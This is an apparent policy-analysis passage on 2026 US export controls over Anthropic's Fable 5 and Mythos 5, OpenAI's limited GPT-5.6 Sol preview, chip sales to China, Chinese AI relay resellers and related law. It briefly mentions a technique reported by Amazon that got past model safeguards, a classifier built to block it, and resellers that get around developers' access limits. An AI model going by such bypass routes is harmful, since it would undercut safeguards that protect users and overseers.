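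Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration of an exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could already get from a Chinese model.

The administration said Amazon had raised concerns that Anthropic failed to take seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.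 He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which makes the basis for the order harder to understand.

The order is also hard to reconcile with BIS's own view of remote access. If using a hosted program from abroad is not an export, it is unclear why a foreigner should need an export license to chat with Fable 5. Anthropic complied within hours instead of contesting the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, so there was no known earlier case to settle the question.

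Reactions in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) divided roughly over whether Anthropic had brought this on itself. Some saw it as further punishment for the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a weapon, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it absurd to deny the British access to a model while favoring sales of advanced chips to China.

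Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported. Four days later he dropped the license requirement for both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to watch for security problems and fix them, help write standards for later models, and tell officials about any malicious use it found, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

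Anthropic described its part of the agreement in more detail. It promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work toward a voluntary industry standard. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July under what Bove (2026) called a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. None of these conditions concerned where customers were or who owned them.

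### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI avoided a government order by agreeing to a request. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its most powerful model, to a small group of partners. The company said that the government had asked for a limited preview and that it had told the government who was taking part. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 partners by name, which would give it much more control than receiving a list.

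OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said it should not become the normal way to release models, as Fortune (2026) reported. The preview lasted 13 days. General release followed on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

The request to OpenAI went beyond an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, which told agencies to set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release. But OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's best models were still under an export order. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers did not follow the voluntary route. OpenAI's limit on Sol was a company limit because no law required it, but the company would have taken a considerable risk by refusing.

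The preview had little to do with China. It excluded an American hospital as well as a Chinese-owned one, and OpenAI applied its usual country list after the preview ended.

### How do company limits and law compare?

Whether company limits can take the place of government controls depends on the kind of control. Apart from its penalties, the June order had few of the advantages that people usually expect from a law. A published rule would have more of them but would take much longer.

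| | Company limit | Order to one company, as in June 2026 | Published rule or statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds rival developers? | No | No | Yes, if US jurisdiction reaches them |
| Penalties | Closed account, perhaps a lawsuit | Fines or prison for the developer's violations | Fines or prison, possibly for customers too |
| Information behind it | The developer's own records | Government tests, intelligence and company reports | The same, plus anything the rule makes companies collect |
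| Speed | Days | Hours | Months or years |
| Precision | Limited by what the developer can check | All foreign nationals | Can include thresholds and exceptions |
| Openness | Published terms, private decisions | Private letter | Published text, usually with public comment |
| Appeal | To the developer | License application or negotiation | License application, with limited help from courts |

Company limits and government controls differ most in their penalties. When Ant and ByteDance paid for their staff to use Claude, they risked losing the accounts. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. That threat would probably deter a large company with offices in the United States, but not a reseller who uses a false name and lives in a country that won't extradite him.

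Penalties also depend on enforcement. BIS added no names to its export blacklist between October 2025 and the July hearing, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. Meanwhile, BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

The government can learn things that developers can't, such as which Chinese laboratory works for the military under another name. Developers have the requests, the payment records and the technical traces that link one account to another. Each needs the other's information, and a law can require companies to share or collect it. The November chip rule, quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), for example, requires data centers to check their customers for "direct or indirect ownership or control".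 A law on model access would probably work the same way, so it would rely on the same phone numbers, passports and company registers as the developers' own limits, and lead to the same mistakes. A legal duty might even cause more mistakes, since a developer that faces prosecution for admitting the wrong customer has more reason to refuse doubtful ones.

Companies can usually set limits faster than legislators can pass laws, but not always faster than officials can issue orders. Lutnick's order took effect three days after Anthropic released the models. Kessler explained that BIS can privately tell a company that it needs a license, through an "is-informed" letter, without the formal approval from other departments that license decisions go through. BIS acted faster by skipping steps that might have revealed that Anthropic couldn't sort customers by nationality. Anthropic's ownership rule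 is also broad, but the company chose a test that it could at least try to apply.

Neither the companies nor the government has a strong record on openness. Anthropic publishes its ownership rule but not how it calculates ownership or how many accounts it closes under the rule. Lutnick issued his order in a private letter, which the public learned about from Anthropic and the press. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Even the November rule took effect without prior public comment, although BIS is accepting comments until January 2027.

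A customer that loses its account can appeal only to the company that closed it. A developer under an export order can apply for a license or negotiate, as Anthropic did, but the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. The developer could still argue that the order violated the Constitution, though it would have to do without its product during the case. A customer that loses access because of an order to its supplier, like the Americans who lost Fable 5, has no obvious place to appeal.

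### What does one company's refusal deny?

When a company refuses a customer, the customer loses only the difference between the refused model and the best one it can still buy.

Suppose company A's model scores 100 on a capability measure and its American rival B's scores 97. If A refuses a Chinese-owned customer and B accepts it, the customer loses 3 points of capability, while A loses the entire sale. If the customer would have paid A $1 million a year, most of that money may now go to B, which can spend it on improving its own model.

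Now suppose that the best Chinese model scores 90. The table shows what the customer loses, depending on who refuses it.

| Who refuses the customer | Best model still on sale to it | Customer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| A only | 97 | 3 |
| B only | 100 | 0 |
| Both A and B | 90 | 10 |

The customer loses 3 points if only A refuses to serve it, nothing if only B does, and 10 if both do. The other 7 points therefore depend on both companies refusing. Neither has much reason to go first, since A would lose sales for a refusal that achieves little and B gains customers by waiting. A law that bound both would remove this problem, because neither would lose sales to the other.

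The law's effect would also depend on how good Chinese models are. Even if perfectly enforced, an American law could deny the customer at most the 10 points between the best American model and the best Chinese one, or 4 points if the Chinese model improved to 96. The order against Fable 5 had the same limitation because, according to Anthropic's evidence, the disputed ability was already available from both OpenAI and Moonshot.

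The real market resembles the example because OpenAI and Google have sold to companies that Anthropic refuses, so those companies lost Claude but kept GPT and Gemini. The argument also applies to distillation. American security agencies named four families of American models that Chinese labs had copied from, and a lab that couldn't get Claude's answers could still try to get answers from the others.

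But a single score may not show what matters to a customer, because some tasks require a minimum level of ability. If breaking into a well-defended network takes a model that scores 98, A's refusal denies the customer that ability completely, even though the gap is only 3 points. The refusal makes no meaningful difference to a customer who wants to summarize contracts, if that takes a score of only 60. One company's limit is therefore most useful when its model can do something dangerous that no other model on sale can do, and it stays useful only until a rival catches up.

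Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5 fits this case better than its ownership rule does. Anthropic describes the model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, and from the start it gave access only to a few partners. This kept the ability from nearly everyone, regardless of nationality. The ownership rule instead denies ordinary models, which have close substitutes, to companies such as banks and hotel chains that would never have used them to attack a network.

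Customers also care about more than capability. The developers Afra Wang met in Shanghai and Hangzhou preferred Claude to other coding tools, and a company that has built its software around one model has to spend time and money to switch. Losing access therefore hurts customers more than the gap in scores between models would alone, at least for a while. However, a customer that is refused may move to a rival that monitors it less closely, which would make misuse harder to notice.

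### Why refuse anyway?

Defenders of Anthropic's limit can argue that it sets a norm. The company gave up revenue that it estimated at several hundred million dollars, and showed that a developer could refuse Chinese-owned customers and still grow quickly. If OpenAI and Google followed, the customer in the example would lose 10 points instead of 3.

Company limits have not taken the place of government controls so far. In July 2026, ten months after Anthropic announced its rule, the Financial Times asked two other companies about their Singapore sales, and both defended them. Anthropic is also more likely to have borrowed the idea for its rule from the government's similar chip controls than to have influenced them, because BIS had applied those controls to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies since 2023.

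Creating the norm by agreement would also be risky for the companies, because American antitrust law can treat a deal among competitors to refuse certain customers as an illegal boycott, even if they have good motives. Each company can adopt the same rule independently, but then each has to trust that the others won't take its customers. Anthropic seems to recognize that voluntary action has limits. After the Fable 5 episode, it called for strong regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer.

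A better reply is that company limits fill a gap in the law. No export rule generally stops a developer from selling access to Alibaba, so a developer that thinks such sales are dangerous has to decide for itself whether to refuse them. It isn't obliged to sell just because its rivals will. This is a good defense of Anthropic's right to refuse, and perhaps of its conscience, but it doesn't increase the 3 points. It also leaves the company to decide which gaps to fill, and Anthropic's choice keeps out competitors as well as possible suppliers to the Chinese military.

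A company's contract can still forbid things that are hard to write into law. Distillation is hard to outlaw because it also has legitimate uses. Anthropic can prohibit customers from distilling its models without permission and close the account of anyone it catches, whereas Congress would have to define the offense clearly enough for a court to convict someone.

Finally, a company can act before lawmakers do. By December 2026, Anthropic's ownership rule had been in force for 15 months, while the Remote Access Security Act was still pending in the Senate 20 months after Lawler introduced it. But acting early helped only to the extent that the rule denied its targets something they couldn't get elsewhere, and for ordinary uses they could buy a close substitute throughout those 15 months.

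A developer has its clearest advantage over the government before release, when only the developer knows in detail what its model can do and legislators may not have heard of it. It can delay the model, or sell it first to customers it knows well, without waiting for anyone to prove a danger. The June executive order could reduce this advantage by giving officials an earlier look, but developers can decline to show them the model. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler pointed to the power BIS had used against Anthropic, though BIS had used it only after the model was on sale.

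## Where do company limits conflict with government policy?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. By then it had spent six months approving the sale of almost 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, some of which Anthropic refuses to serve in any country. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler, the head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed his staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip faster. Anthropic wants stricter rules on chips than the administration does. Chinese police have detained at least one person for reselling foreign models, which helps Anthropic enforce a limit that the Chinese government does not want to support.

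### Chips for companies that Anthropic refuses

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the approvals for chip exports to China on 19 November, the day BIS tightened its rule on rented chips. The licenses cover 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That is about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, gives figures for four buyers, all of which Anthropic's ownership rule excludes.

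| Buyer | Chips approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | Joined the 1260H list | OpenAI or Google sales to its Singapore unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 | Confirmed |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 | Confirmed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 | Confirmed |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 | None reported |

The Pentagon added three of the four companies to its list only after these approvals, so the Commerce Department was not ignoring their listing. Tencent was already on the list and received the largest approval of the four.

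A rough calculation shows why Anthropic objects. If Alibaba received all 75,000 chips, they were all H200s, and they ran at 40 percent of their top speed while training a model, they would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 39 days. The Biden administration's abandoned rule restricted exports of closed models trained with more operations than that, but with the chips Alibaba could train such a model itself.

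But most of the approved chips may never have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the licenses are marked "Approved, not shipped". *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter, and had left Chinese data centers out of its next forecast. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

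### The argument over chips

Anthropic praised much of the White House's AI plan in July 2025 but criticized the administration for letting Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a weaker chip than the H200. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is exaggerated, but the argument behind it is serious. If computing power is what Chinese developers lack most, as Anthropic believes, then a chip, which nobody can take back after the sale, helps them more than a Claude account would.

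The administration's main reply is that China should depend on American technology. Defending the H20 in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack" and stressed that the chip was far from America's best. Five months later, the administration approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, though Nvidia's newer chips are faster.

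Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the controls a failure. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had spurred Chinese rivals to improve. He has also argued that China's military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. Nvidia gains from selling more chips, but Huang's point about rivals doesn't depend on his motives, because Huawei's chip sales fund the design of better chips.

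The January 2026 approval also came with conditions. Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* lists a cap at half the number of chips sold in the United States, a ban on military use, and a payment to the US government of up to 25 percent of the revenue. Chinese buyers must have compliance procedures that include screening their own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Trusting buyers to comply conflicts directly with Anthropic's reasoning about Chinese law. If Beijing can order a company to cooperate whatever it has promised, Washington is relying on promises that the buyer may be unable to keep.

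Much of the disagreement is about whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. Suppose Chinese companies want a million chips and Chinese factories can make 600,000 of equal quality. If Nvidia sells those companies 300,000, China has 900,000 instead of 600,000, and Huawei still sells everything it makes. If Chinese factories could make the full million, Nvidia's 300,000 would mostly take sales from Huawei. Requests for 3.4 million chips in six months suggest China is closer to the first situation, although buyers who expect a cap have a reason to ask for more than they need.

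The dependence argument also works only if Beijing accepts being dependent, which it has been reluctant to do. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

Congress is closer to Anthropic's position on chip exports than the White House is. After a classified briefing in April 2026, the Republican chairs of the House intelligence and foreign affairs committees said that chip controls had strengthened the American lead and called for closing the loopholes in them (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). One of the chairs, Brian Mast, had warned in January that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell to it freely. His AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip exports to adversaries and ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips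 to China for two years (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). The foreign affairs committee approved the bill 42 to 2 despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026).

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, objected that the bill would limit the president's options. ArcaMax reports that he endorsed a post describing it as a handicap to Trump's ability to position the United States against China. The objection has some merit because being able to offer or withhold chips gives a president more to bargain with, though the bargaining only works if he is willing to withhold them.

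The dependence argument applies better to model access than to chips. OpenAI can cut off a customer's access to its models almost immediately, whereas Tencent can keep using a delivered chip for years. By that reasoning, OpenAI's and Google's sales in Singapore fit the administration's policy better than Anthropic's refusals do. Anthropic could reply that a customer who distills Claude can also keep using the resulting model after losing access.

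### The program to export American AI

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program to promote exports of American AI. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and the government can help with financing and diplomacy. The aim is for other countries to build on American technology instead of China's.

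Anthropic shares that aim, and the order does not require anyone to sell to China and tells participants to comply with export controls. The conflict could arise in other countries. If a government in Southeast Asia bought a package that included Claude for its local businesses, Anthropic's rule would exclude those with Chinese parent companies. The government might reasonably prefer an American model that all its companies could use, or a Chinese open-weight model that nobody could withdraw.

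Anthropic's country list could cause similar trouble because it leaves out places that OpenAI serves, such as Ethiopia. The program's supporters could answer that a package can include more than one developer's models. Both problems are less serious than the disagreement over chips, where Anthropic opposes sales that the government has approved.

### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about military use of Claude, not China. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation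 Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic excludes Chinese-owned companies through the same kind of control that troubled the Pentagon in this case. A military has good reason to worry about a supplier that could change or withdraw a tool during an operation. But a developer that gave up all such control would also struggle to exclude Alibaba. As far as is publicly known, the government has not asked Anthropic to drop its rule on Chinese ownership. The ruling therefore threatens that rule only indirectly, by making it riskier for a developer to attach its own conditions.

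### China's action against relay services

In China, people call the unofficial resellers "AI relay stations". *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), is the fullest account of the police action against them. In May 2026 a Shanghai operator known online as Guapi announced he was closing his service. He wrote that Shanghai police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, then released him on bail. He said he expected a conviction, had handed over his proceeds, and could not refund his customers. Some other operators shut down when they read his post.

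Most of the details come from Guapi, who is awaiting trial and may be careful about what he says. One detention also doesn't amount to a national crackdown.

On 8 June the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about relay services. The state news agency's website, 新华网, reprinted it as *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026). Jiang's *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026) reported that more Chinese developers were turning to these services for American models. The ministry warned that operators may keep users' data and sell it to model developers, pass off weak models as strong ones, plant malicious code, or send data abroad without the required approvals, which could expose state secrets. It advised people to use properly authorized platforms and remove sensitive details from what they submit, but it did not tell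 them to stop using relay services altogether.

The ministry also mentioned that users can get past the foreign developers' own restrictions. It described this as one of the services' conveniences, along with low prices and easy payment, and did not list it among the dangers, so it evidently did not regard breaking Anthropic's terms as the offense.

Its worries were still reasonable. China Newsweek reported that a research group including Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested more than 400 relay services and found nine that inserted malicious code.

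Beijing and Anthropic sometimes object to the same act for different reasons. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told the magazine that some operators sell model developers complete records of users' conversations, especially conversations about programming. The ministry considers this a leak of Chinese citizens' data, while Anthropic considers it distillation. An operator who stopped selling the records would address one of the ministry's concerns but would still break Anthropic's rules by serving people in China.

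Shao added that Chinese courts may treat bypassing a foreign platform's technical protections as illegal intrusion into a computer system. She thought an operator with monthly sales of 500,000 yuan and more than 10,000 users could face three to seven years in prison. If courts agree, Chinese criminal law would protect the barriers that American developers built to keep Chinese users out, and the penalties would be much harsher than a closed account.

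The American limits also help make the relay business illegal in China. According to Shao, a lawful platform needs Chinese internet licenses and official agency agreements with the developers whose models it sells. It can get these agreements for Chinese models but not for Claude or GPT, because they have no authorized agents in mainland China. A developer could remove that obstacle by appointing an agent, but it would then have to deal with China's filing rules. An entrepreneur told the magazine that his platform offers more than 300 models, all with official permission, so Beijing seems to want to regulate the trade rather than end it.

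Resale of American models has continued. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and other models. In late November, six months after Guapi's announcement, Feldman (2026) wrote in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that such resellers were still advertising openly. Chinese police could probably close a business that advertises openly if they made it a priority.

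### Could China punish a developer for refusing customers?

China has several laws against foreign sanctions, but most are poorly suited to restrictions that a company chooses to impose. Article 12 of the 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids companies from carrying out discriminatory measures that a foreign country has taken against Chinese citizens or organizations, and lets the injured party sue. Anthropic adopted its ownership rule itself, so no foreign country's measure is involved. The commerce ministry's 2021 blocking rules also target foreign laws and measures, in this case those that stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with third countries.

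If Congress required developers to refuse Chinese-owned companies, the 2021 law would cover those refusals much more clearly than it covers Anthropic's voluntary rule now.

The Unreliable Entity List, which China's commerce ministry created in 2020, is the better fit. The ministry can list a foreign company that violates "normal market transaction principles" by breaking off normal dealings with a Chinese company or discriminating against it, if this causes serious harm. No foreign government needs to be involved. The ministry can then restrict the listed company's trade with China and investments there, keep its staff out of the country, and fine it. Officials could also use Article 15 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which allows countermeasures against foreign organizations that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests, terms that officials could interpret broadly.

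A case against Anthropic would still have weak points. Anthropic has never sold in mainland China, so it has no normal dealings there to break off. The strongest complaint would come from a Chinese parent company whose foreign subsidiary lost an existing Claude contract in September 2025. But the subsidiary is legally a foreign company, and it could have switched to GPT or a Chinese model.

The nearest precedent is the case of PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein. The ministry listed PVH in February 2025 after investigating whether it had improperly boycotted cotton from Xinjiang. This shows that Beijing will punish a company for refusing Chinese business. However, US law largely bans imports of goods made with that cotton, so PVH had less choice than Anthropic did.

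No such action against Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for refusing Chinese customers is publicly known. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic described Chinese restrictions on American models as possible. Beijing may have decided that listing Anthropic would achieve little, since the company has no sales in China to lose. By contrast, Illumina, which the ministry listed on the same day as PVH, sold gene-sequencing machines in China and later lost the right to export them there. Google would have more to lose than Anthropic because Chinese exporters buy its advertising, but it also refuses fewer Chinese customers. If Beijing penalized a developer for withholding a chatbot, it would also be demanding a service that its own rules would probably keep from the public.

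### Singapore and Hong Kong

Neither Singapore nor Hong Kong is known to have taken a public position on Anthropic's ownership rule. Singapore's statements on chips are the closest guide to its thinking. In early 2025, when American officials were asking whether restricted Nvidia chips had reached DeepSeek through Singapore, its trade ministry said it expected American companies to follow US export controls. Ministers added that they did not want businesses to use their ties to the country to get around other countries' controls. Those statements concerned laws rather than a company's own terms. If Anthropic refuses to serve a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore, the government has no foreign law to respect and loses some of the benefit of hosting the firm.

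Singapore has avoided choosing between American and Chinese models in its own AI projects. AI Singapore, a national research program, has built versions of its Southeast Asian language model on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

The ownership rule may also encourage Chinese founders to leave China. If the owners and the headquarters both move to Singapore, the company may become eligible for Claude. Singapore could gain from such moves, but Beijing has resisted losing AI companies this way. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company whose founders had moved from China to Singapore.

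Hong Kong has mostly responded to its exclusion by building a substitute. In July 2024, as OpenAI prepared to block access more strictly, the city's technology secretary, Sun Dong, said that civil servants were testing a locally developed assistant for editing documents. He said Hong Kong could not easily get companies like Microsoft or Google to pay for such projects in its current situation. In February 2025, the research center behind the tool presented a new model based on one from DeepSeek. The American limits seem to have strengthened a Chinese alternative, though the Hong Kong government might have wanted its own model anyway.

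### Nationality and discrimination law

Anthropic's published rules concern location and ownership, so anyone suing over nationality would first have to show that their passport was the real reason for a refusal. Reports from Chinese passport holders are mixed and don't settle whether this happens. Even with proof, the outcome would depend heavily on where the person lived.

In Singapore she would probably have little legal protection. The constitution's guarantee of equality limits the state, and the Workplace Fairness Act of 2025 covers nationality only in employment. Hong Kong's Race Discrimination Ordinance covers services and bars discrimination based on national origin, but it excludes distinctions based on nationality or citizenship.

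British law is much stricter. The Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race and covers businesses that serve the public. A company can't justify direct discrimination based on nationality by citing a good purpose such as security, although there are exceptions for discrimination that the law requires. A rule based on where customers live or have their headquarters is easier to defend. It might count as indirect discrimination if it put Chinese citizens at a particular disadvantage, but the developer could argue that it was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

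Companies may be able to sue too. In 2015 Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a company could bring a discrimination claim based on the characteristics of a person connected with it. A London firm might argue that Anthropic refused it because its owners were Chinese. Anthropic would answer that it refused the firm because of where the owners live, and that it would accept the same people if they lived in London.

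The most important law may be California's, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based there. The state's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate against people within the state by national origin, citizenship or immigration status. In 2019 the California Supreme Court decided that a person excluded by a website's terms of service could sue without first signing up. A Chinese citizen in San Francisco who lost access to Claude only because of her citizenship would therefore have a plausible claim, but someone in Shanghai would not.

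State law cannot override a valid federal requirement. A developer that refused access to a Chinese citizen living in the United States under an export order like the one in June would therefore have a defense that it lacks when it acts by choice. This gives developers a legal reason, as well as a practical one, not to screen users by nationality on their own initiative. If the federal government wants to exclude such users, it will probably have to order companies to do it.
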